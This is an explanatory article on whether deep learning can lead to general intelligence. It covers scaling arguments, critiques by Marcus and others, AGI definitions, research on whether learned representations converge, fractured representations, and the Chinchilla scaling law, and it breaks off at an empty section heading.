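# The limits of deep learning as a route to general intelligence, and what its successors would keep

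## What it means to say that deep learning is not enough

Deep learning is a way of building AI systems by training neural networks with many layers, adjusting the numbers inside each network to reduce its errors. Most prominent AI systems of the past decade use it, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding assistants. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine's ability to do the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 over whether deep learning can lead to AGI.

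People mean different things when they say that deep learning is "not enough". Some think that large networks need a better memory or a way to keep learning after release. Others expect a different learning algorithm to be needed, and a few would abandon neural networks as the basis altogether. The claim also depends on how they define general intelligence, and on whether they think deep learning can never do something, would take too many resources to do it, or just has not done it yet.

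### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique of the field by the psychologist Gary Marcus, explains the idea using a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The input layer holds the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, makes a simple adjustment to the sum, such as turning negative values into zero, and passes on the result. Further "hidden" layers do the same with the output of the layer before. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and the unit with the highest value gives the answer. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are no better than guesses.

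Training needs examples with known answers. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the network's output and the right label into a single number, *L*. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back from the output through the layers and calculates, for each weight *w*, how much *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. Gradient descent uses that figure to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

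*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate, *η*, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over the whole set of examples, usually many times. The image-recognition network that set off the present boom in 2012 had 60 million weights and was trained on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories. Nobody specifies what the hidden layers should detect. Their units come to respond to features such as horizontal lines or more complex parts of a picture, and the numbers they produce for an input form the network's learned representation of it.

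LLMs apply the same procedure to text. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the network processes a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. The text itself provides the labels. Developers then tune the same weights using people's judgements of the model's answers and, increasingly, judgements by other AI models. In reinforcement learning, a further stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training makes whatever led to a good outcome more likely. The developers then freeze the weights. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an overview of the dispute by the AI news site Transformer, mentions this freezing as one reason someone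 might doubt that such models learn as animals do.

### The case for scaling

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern he found repeated across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. The program improves at once, which is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that uses more computation overtakes it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later, when search was combined with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced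 hand-designed edge detectors with networks that have little built in beyond convolution, which lets a network recognize the same object anywhere in an image.

Sutton argues that because computation gets exponentially cheaper, methods that can use more of it will win over a span slightly longer than a typical research project. He names two such methods, search and learning, and advises researchers to build in only the means of discovery and none of their own discoveries.

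In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that "prosaic" AGI now seemed possible, meaning a system that replicates human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. The passage is quoted in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, an inventory by the research group AI Impacts. The argument has since gained a good deal of evidence. The error of language models falls along fairly regular curves as developers add data and computation, and according to the publication Transformer there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". His list of what matters has seven items, beginning with computation, data and the quality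 of the data, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. His interviewer fairly objected that pretraining had public trends across many orders of magnitude of computation, whereas nobody has published a comparable law for the reinforcement learning that developers now rely on.

Sutton's lesson supports LLMs in particular less than people often suppose. A successor could drop next-word prediction, and even backpropagation, and still prove him right, as long as it learned or searched and improved with more computation. His own history includes such a succession, in which the statistical models that had won in speech recognition later gave way to deep learning.

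### Three positions under one name

One view is that current methods are enough when scaled up. AI Impacts uses "current methods" to mean techniques that are already known, with no qualitatively new ideas. Amodei's position is close to this view.

Another view is that deep learning is enough with additions. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning, though he also saw plenty of room for progress with existing techniques. Marcus took a similar position. He wanted to join networks to symbolic systems, which handle explicit rules and variables, and wrote that the field did not need to abandon deep learning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is also close to this view, although he is famous for arguing that scaling LLMs will not produce human-level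 AI. He objects to one use of deep learning, and the architecture he proposes is itself a trained neural network. It predicts a compressed description of what comes next, whereas an LLM predicts the next word.

The remaining position is that something else must replace deep learning. In *The AI Race*, published in a peer-reviewed journal, Sublime (2024) argued that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI because of the nature of the technology and its learning bottlenecks. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) went further, arguing that neither scaling alone nor any single architectural advance could produce AGI. Bakshi, a lawyer, derives 23 constraints from AI research, anthropology, law and economics but examines only six in depth, so the paper carries limited weight. If Bakshi were right, the argument would count as much against most proposed replacements as against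 LLMs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of backpropagation, seemed to favor replacement when he told Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of the algorithm, but the capsule networks he was then working on were also neural networks.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, an interview of 27 August 2019 with a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, shows how much the wording matters. When asked whether current techniques would lead to human-level AI, Gleave said that it depended on how narrowly one defined them. He gave a 10–20% chance to small variants of current techniques, meaning that the field already had the right algorithms and needed a few tricks and more computation. He gave 40–50% to a broader class, AGI that a typical AI researcher of the day could understand from a PhD thesis without too much work, and about 50% to something radically different.

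These three figures overlap because the broader class includes the small variants. Subtracting the small variants leaves between 20 and 40 percentage points for methods that are new but would not baffle a researcher from 2019. Gleave said that the field might have replaced backpropagation and even gradient descent with "something similar", in the way that evolutionary algorithms, which keep whichever random variations score best, resemble gradient descent. He excluded only a deep theoretical insight on the scale of a new field of mathematics. If "deep learning" means gradient descent on layered networks, an AGI built with such methods would refute the claim that deep learning suffices, yet it would hardly be a break with the past. One of the interviewers lost track of which definition they were using and had to ask.

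Gleave gave the low figure because systems had no good solution to memory, transferred little from one task to another, often failed when developers moved them from simulation to a real robot, and needed enormous amounts of experience. He doubted that one trick would fix all of this, though he found it "somewhat plausible" that existing algorithms would do much better with 10,000 times the computation. He also argued that AI had already been through symbolic programs, expert systems and Bayesian methods, so it would be surprising if the currently popular approach were the right one. These were one person's views more than three years before ChatGPT, so the percentages are weak evidence about the odds today.

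### The inventory of alleged limits

In the same year, AI Impacts collected the published arguments against current methods. The last three rows below list arguments from what forecasters call the outside view, which are based on the record of comparable efforts rather than the details of the technology.

| Alleged limit | The argument |
|---|---|
| Innate knowledge | Intelligence needs prior knowledge that engineers cannot feasibly instil by training, evolve artificially or write in by hand |
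| Data hunger | Training to human level would take more data than people can generate or collect |
| Causal models | Systems lack rich, flexible models of what causes what |
| Compositionality | They do not systematically combine known meanings into new ones |
| Symbolic rules | They extract statistical patterns where people learn abstract rules |
| Hierarchical structure | They handle nested structure badly, such as clauses within clauses |
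| Transfer learning | Lessons from one task do not carry over to similar tasks |
| Common sense | They lack the everyday understanding that people bring to language and new situations |
| Lack of progress | Tasks set decades ago, such as skilled use of a robot arm, remain unsolved |
| Past predictions | Earlier researchers wrongly expected the methods of their day to reach human level |
| Other fields | Some scientific problems took a century or more |

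AI Impacts took no position on how strong the arguments are, and it cited works that plausibly support pessimism even where their authors had not drawn that conclusion. It left out arguments that a machine might perform as well as a person but lack consciousness or some other inner quality. It noted that one can dispute the entries on missing capacities by denying either that general intelligence requires the capacity or that current methods are unable to produce it. Marcus, alone or with others, is a source for all eight technical entries, although Judea Pearl, Brenden Lake, Jerry Fodor and others independently support some of them.

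The outside-view arguments are weaker than they look because they depend so much on the choice of comparison. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared AI with the detection of gravitational waves, which came 99 years after Einstein predicted them. Sutton, also reasoning from history, compared it with chess, Go and speech recognition, and reached nearly the opposite outlook. One of the list's own examples of a stubborn task, open-ended question answering, has since become routine for chatbots.

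### Cannot, cannot affordably, has not yet

Marcus's critique lists ten challenges. A few, such as the opacity of networks and the difficulty of engineering with them, concern trust and convenience more than whether AGI is possible. The others combine stronger and weaker claims, which need different evidence.

A claim that deep learning cannot do something has to hold however large the network and the training set become. Marcus's best candidate comes from an experiment he first ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, f(x) = x, with the numbers in binary, so that 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. All the training numbers were even. The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 (1110) for 15 (1111), for example. This is probably because no training example had switched on the output unit for the last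 digit, so gradient descent had only pushed that unit towards staying off. Adding more units or layers did not help.

The 1997 result shows a limit on one kind of network with one way of encoding numbers, and it does not automatically extend to others. As Marcus acknowledged, convolution solves a related problem, recognizing an object that moves across an image, by applying the same weights at every position. To extend the 1997 result to deep learning as a whole, one would have to show that no architecture or choice of training data could do for rules in general what convolution does for position. Marcus wrote that there was as yet no general solution, but he did not claim to have shown that one was impossible.

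Some critics accept that deep learning could reach general intelligence in principle but argue that it would need impractical amounts of data or computation. Marcus allowed that with infinite amounts of both, there might be little need for any other technique. The "data hunger" objection, as AI Impacts phrased it, is of this kind, and so was Hinton's worry that vision networks might need exponentially more labelled pictures to cope with new viewpoints. An experiment on a small network cannot settle such a claim, because settling it requires measuring how much data and computation a given skill takes, how fast the supply grows, and how fast researchers find methods that need less.

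Most of Marcus's headings contain the words "thus far", and claims that systems have *not yet* done something are the easiest to test and the quickest to go out of date. He cited work by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who inserted a distracting sentence into passages that question-answering systems had to read; across sixteen models, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. That was sound evidence about the models of 2017. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning on questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, gave full marks for common sense to GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released five years after his critique.

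### What would count as general intelligence

The same paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, offers the most detailed definition now in use. It counts a system as an AGI if it matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, measures them with adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people, and weights each at 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 4 for working memory. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This unevenness is more interesting than the totals, which date from 2025 and don't cover newer models.

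AI Impacts used a different standard, taken from a survey of AI researchers. It requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work, so even a flawless mind would fail without a capable robot body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills and treat full economic replacement as a separate milestone. They cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have used another test, whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. Bakshi, drawing on the AI researcher François Chollet, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire competence in any domain and emphasizes how efficiently a system does so. On this view, a machine that needed a thousand times more examples than a person would fall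 short even if it became equally skilled.

Judgments of how close GPT-4 came to AGI depend on how AGI is defined. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one group of researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 because it solved novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Hendrycks and colleagues put it at barely a quarter of the way to AGI. Sublime, discussing the same generation of systems, considered AGI remote because he defined it as something that would far surpass the most gifted human minds.

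The choice of definition affects the answer most in the case of memory. Developers make up for frozen weights by giving a model very long inputs or a searchable store of notes. If the standard is doing work better and more cheaply than people do, these workarounds are acceptable as long as the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions" and give no credit for them under long-term memory. But they suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, which is still deep learning. A zero on their memory test is therefore evidence against scaling current systems unchanged, but it barely changes the case for replacing neural networks.

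The scoring method proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues has drawn objections. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that retained nothing between sessions could be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the definition itself leaves open whether a system must act on its own or need only perform well when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated Reynolds's objection. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

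## Learned representations and the case that successors will need them

Most researchers who think deep learning is not enough would still keep its learned representations. LeCun's proposed architecture relies on them, and so do the combinations of networks and symbols that Marcus wanted.

### From an input to a point in space

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers with one number per unit. The numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In an LLM, every word or word fragment starts with a vector called an embedding, which the model looks up in a table. The table's entries are weights, adjusted in training like any others. Later layers change the vector to fit the context. In a transformer, the design behind most LLMs, they do this through attention. For each position in the text, the model computes how well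 its vector matches those at other positions, turns the matches into fractions that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions. The vector for "bank" therefore comes out differently in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

A symbol in a traditional logical program has no internal structure, and its meaning comes from the rules and facts that connect it to other symbols. A fact about Tuesday has no bearing on Thursday until somebody writes a rule that covers both. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their joint Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton argue that the great advantage of vectors is that they generalize automatically. If Tuesday and Thursday have similar vectors, they have similar effects on everything the network computes afterwards. Researchers call such a representation distributed, because many units represent each concept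 and each unit helps represent many concepts.

The two words get similar vectors because they keep similar company. In most sentences one could replace the other without changing what is likely to follow, so gradient descent pushes both vectors in much the same direction. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derived an exact version of this for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. In an idealized world, the best such network satisfies

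*f*(a) · *f*(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

Here *f*(a) is the vector for a, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Its logarithm is about 1.4 if they occur together four times as often as chance, and zero if they are unrelated. Tuesday and Thursday have nearly the same logarithm with "meeting", "evening" and almost every other word, so their vectors must be nearly the same. Next-word prediction does not follow this formula exactly, but it also pushes words used in similar ways toward similar vectors.

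### A worked example

Suppose that a network represents words with only three numbers each. The values below are invented.

| Word | Vector | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| dog | (0.7, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| van | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.8) | −1.3 |
| horse | (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| bus | (−0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | −1.0 |

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For cat and dog the dot product is 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.02 = 1.00, and the cosine is 0.99. For cat and van the cosine is −0.08.

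In this small table, the first number alone is enough to separate the animals from the vehicles. In a real network, a feature is usually spread over many units, and recovering it takes a weighted sum of their values. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors without changing the network. Given labels for cat, dog and van, training might produce the weights (1, 0, −1), which subtract the third number from the first, so that a positive score means an animal. The probe then classifies horse and bus correctly, although it had no labels for them, because the network had already put them in the right region. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to alter the vector and see whether the output changes.

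Real networks represent far more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Three features can share two dimensions if they point in directions 120 degrees apart, for example A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative values leaves only A. When A and B are both present, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which gives about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so the same rule correctly identifies both. When all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that barely interfere. Because features share dimensions, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

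### Why a successor would need something similar

The argument starts from the complexity of raw data. A colour photograph only 200 pixels square consists of 120,000 numbers, and a small movement of the camera changes nearly all of them. Nobody knows how to write down which combinations of these numbers show a dog. Labels supply little of this information. Bengio and colleagues point out that naming one of *N* categories conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand categories. Most of what a system learns about the visual world therefore has to come from the images themselves.

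Researchers tried to supply the structure by hand, and Sutton's history describes the results in vision and speech. Deep networks changed both fields quickly once they worked. In 2009 two graduate students using graphics processors slightly beat the best results on a standard speech test, and by 2012 Google had put a similar network into voice search on Android phones. That year a deep network almost halved the error rate in the main image-recognition competition. Common sense poses the same problem on a larger scale. It rests on an enormous number of facts that people rarely state, and a symbolic program has only the facts that somebody entered and whatever follows from them. Bengio and colleagues think that people and animals acquire this background knowledge largely by observation, without a particular task in mind.

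Learned features also transfer to tasks the network was not trained for. In one method that Bengio and colleagues describe, a network learns without labels to give similar vectors to two crops of the same picture and different vectors to crops of different pictures. Researchers then train a linear classifier, similar to the probe above, on the network's hidden vectors and get excellent results on standard recognition tests. Features can also transfer between kinds of data. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear layer was enough to connect a vision model to an LLM so that the pair could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

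If general intelligence involves coping with raw sensory data, drawing on unstated background knowledge and reusing what was learned elsewhere, then any system that has it needs a component that can do these things. This is a fairly strong case for learned representations, but not for gradient descent, transformers or text prediction in particular. Evolutionary search can produce networks with learned representations, and LeCun's design learns them without predicting text. The step about hand-built symbols relies on the failures of human programmers, so it does not rule out a machine that writes its own symbolic descriptions, which would be learned but need not be vectors.

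A bolder claim is that successors will also keep the contents of the learned representations, because any capable learner ends up representing the world in much the same way.

### Do different networks converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A picture and its caption are partial records of the same event, so a vision model and a language model that are both good enough should represent that event in the same position relative to other events.

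Vectors from two models cannot be compared number by number, since the models may have different dimensions and arrange them differently. The paper compares neighbours instead. Take *n* pictures with captions. For each pair, find the *k* pictures closest to the picture in the vision model, and the *k* captions closest to the caption in the language model. The score is the share that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pairs:

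score = average over *i* of | *N*(vision, *i*) ∩ *N*(language, *i*) | / *k*

With 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 and identical ones would score 1. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, but the best score was only about 0.16. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences. The paper also compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. It suggested that few representations can serve many tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that deep networks favour simple solutions.

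Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity measures rise just because networks get bigger. Wider layers produce more accidental similarity, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeated the whole calculation each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. In 204 pairings of vision and language models, this removed most of the evidence that overall layouts converge. The correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour measure. The models increasingly matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

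Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) ran a more damaging test in *Back into Plato's Cave* by increasing the number of items. They argued that among 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. With millions to choose from, a vision model given a photograph of a car finds cars in the same pose, while a language model given its caption finds captions about the same make. When the collection grew to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall. When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, staying at 1% of its size, agreement between pictures and text held steady. The two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the detail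 within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend, in which more capable models match vision models better. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attributed much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when an LLM cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematics scores showed no significant correlation with alignment. The trend therefore holds with detailed captions, but the tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so they do not address the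 finding about fine detail. With good captions, alignment between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

The case for convergence is stronger within a single kind of data. *Beyond Language* (2026) compared the parts of several LLMs that represent a concept regardless of the format in which it appears. It reports correlations above 0.79 between GPT-2 and Llama, which differ in design and training text, and above 0.90 between two sizes of the same model. Model size can inflate such correlations, so they too need a shuffled baseline.

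The most striking result comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), in which Jha and colleagues trained a system called vec2vec to convert one text model's embeddings into another's without ever giving it the same text embedded by both models. It had to match the two sets of embeddings by their shape, as one might match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. In one pairing, the translated vector's nearest match among 8,192 candidates was the right text 99% of the time. The untranslated vectors scored 0%, as did an established method for matching two sets of points. Two text models must therefore share considerable fine structure, at least on the kind of text used to train and test the translator. Koepke and colleagues caution that such results come from restricted settings and do not extend to large, realistic collections of pictures and text.

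*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it also says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. "Overwhelming" is too strong for the evidence on pictures and text. Nearly all the networks in these comparisons also learned by gradient descent, often from overlapping internet data, so their similarity is weak evidence about a successor that learns in some other way.

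### Comparisons with brains

Comparing networks with brains is the obvious way to test whether a different kind of learner arrives at similar representations. Researchers typically show the same pictures or sentences to a person and a network, and record the person's brain activity and the network's internal vectors. They then work out which items produce similar responses in each, and correlate the two patterns of similarity.

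Huh and colleagues review studies that find substantial alignment between networks and brains. Some attribute the match to training on tasks that the visual system also performs, some to the training data, and some to how general the representations are. Language models trained only on text also represent colours at distances that closely match how different the colours look to people, and statistics on which colours occur together in images give roughly the same layout.

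*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out what should follow if brains and networks approach the same representation. Larger models should match brain data better than smaller ones, models trained on more tasks better than specialists, and models trained on several kinds of data better than those trained on one. These predictions are hard to test. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of similarity measure can change which models appear most brain-like, and that flexible fits with many dimensions can inflate the scores.

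A model and a brain can also represent the same things as similar while working by very different mechanisms. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) conclude that LLMs differ significantly from human brains in how they implement their abilities, and that small changes to a task disrupt their performance where people would cope. The brain evidence makes it more plausible, but does not establish, that a successor with a different learning rule would develop similar representations.

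### Right answers from disordered networks

All of this work compares representations with one another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the representations are any good. Using pictures of a skull as evidence, it rejects the assumption that a network that performs well must also represent its subject well.

The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small neural network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks' weights and wiring between generations. Visitors kept whatever interested them, and nobody set out to draw a skull. Symmetrical shapes, and then face-like ones, appeared in the skull's ancestry long before the skull did.

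Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into ordinary layers, then trained a randomly initialized copy of the same architecture by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' outputs were effectively identical. Because these networks take only a position as input, the response of every hidden unit can also be drawn as an image, and these images differed greatly between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The hidden units of the network trained by gradient descent formed an irregular patchwork, with symmetry appearing only in the final output.

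Changing one weight at a time confirmed the difference. Such changes could open the skull's mouth or make it wink in the evolved network, but they smeared or broke the image in the trained one. The disorder remained when other combinations of units were plotted and when weights were changed in random directions. This is evidence that it was not an illusion caused by looking at single units when the real features are spread over combinations of them.

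They call the disordered kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for each half of the skull. It is entangled because things that ought to be independent affect each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and independent concepts stay separate. The difference is like that between tangled, copy-and-pasted code and clean, modular code that gives the same output.

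If large models are like this, they may fail to apply a principle they have learned in fragments to areas with few training examples. New ideas that depend on extending a regularity would also be harder to reach. A better method of arithmetic learned for calculus would not carry over to physics if the network does arithmetic separately for each. The authors suspect that the order of learning is a partial cause, since an LLM learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method.

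Their evidence about large models is much thinner. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but each time it gave 10 instead of 9 as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025 GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed to replace words in a sentence the same way. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Studies of the insides of models give stronger evidence. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned to track the state of the board, but apparently through a large collection of local rules, including one that applied only when three particular squares were occupied.

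Failures like these are suggestive, but a few trials on superseded models cannot show how current models are organized. Success is ambiguous too, because the skull example shows that a network with disordered representations can still produce perfect output. The paper also suggests that superposition may result from fractured circuitry, although the three-feature example above shows that features can share dimensions in an orderly way.

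An obvious objection is that the network was trained to produce only one image, a skull, whereas the arguments for convergence rely on many tasks forcing a network towards a common solution. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on vast numbers of skulls might eventually bring the fragments together, but they say it might just as well produce more fragments with a lower error.

Some evidence supports the more hopeful possibility. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict sequences generated by several independent processes gave each process its own part of the representation, even when they had ample room for a single joint one. The data were artificial and had independent parts to find. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examined real LLMs on questions with an unstated middle step, such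 as identifying a university's country to find its telephone calling code. Copying the internal vector for the middle step from one type of question into another influenced the answer there, as one would expect if the model reuses a single representation. The effect was clear in the version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, while the version with 2 billion had only a weak and noisy form of the mechanism. This comparison suggests that scale helps, but it covers only one family of models and one kind of reasoning.

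Bloated networks may result more from pursuing a single goal than from gradient descent itself. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, evolutionary search also produced them when it had a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who also worked on the skull paper, have since found a way to get more orderly networks from gradient descent (*Are UFOs Real?*, 2026). They train a second network, called a unified factored organizer, to compress and rebuild the main network's internal patterns. The main network must then lower its task error while keeping its patterns easy to compress, which favors regular patterns. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this gave visibly more symmetrical hidden units.

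They also tested the method on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 97 as hours do after 12. Small transformers typically memorize the training examples early and solve unseen ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. In the comparison run, a transformer fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems. With the organizer, the typical run reached that accuracy in about a twelfth as many steps. Both versions used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. Whether the method would improve an LLM is still open.

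## How much data deep learning needs compared with people

Deep learning's need for large amounts of data is the easiest of its alleged limits to measure. Researchers can track how a network's error falls as it trains on more text, and compare the amount of text with how much a person sees and hears.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on different amounts of text. They counted the text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and fitted the final loss *L* with

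*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and *B*/*D*ᵇ the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

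The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.083, a data penalty of 0.163 and a total loss of about 1.94. To halve the data penalty, *D* to the power 0.28 has to double, so *D* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, to roughly 17 trillion tokens. This would lower the loss by only 0.08. Halving the penalty again would take about 200 trillion tokens.

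But small drops in loss can matter a good deal. Gopher, an earlier model, used the same amount of computation as Chinchilla but had four times as many weights and was trained on about a quarter of the text. By the formula, Gopher's loss is only about 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU knowledge test and Gopher 60.0%.

The factor of twelve is now mostly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph and refitted the formula. They got a data exponent of 0.366, so halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times the data. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them.

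Later work has also questioned the shape of the formula. Adding the two penalties assumes that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and data together brings an extra benefit, and they added an exponent to the sum of the penalties to account for it. This cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another team's. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recommends dropping the formula and fitting the results with a small neural network.

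None of these corrections removes the diminishing returns, which now have a partial explanation. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the data exponent from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much more predictable the next token becomes as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their predictions closely matched the results of models of two designs trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. If the theory also holds for the largest models, the slope depends largely on the text, and a better network might lower the whole curve without making it much steeper. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) points out that filtering noise out of the text also lets a model reach a lower loss with the same computation, so a raw count of tokens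 exaggerates how much a network needs.

### Words, pictures and miles

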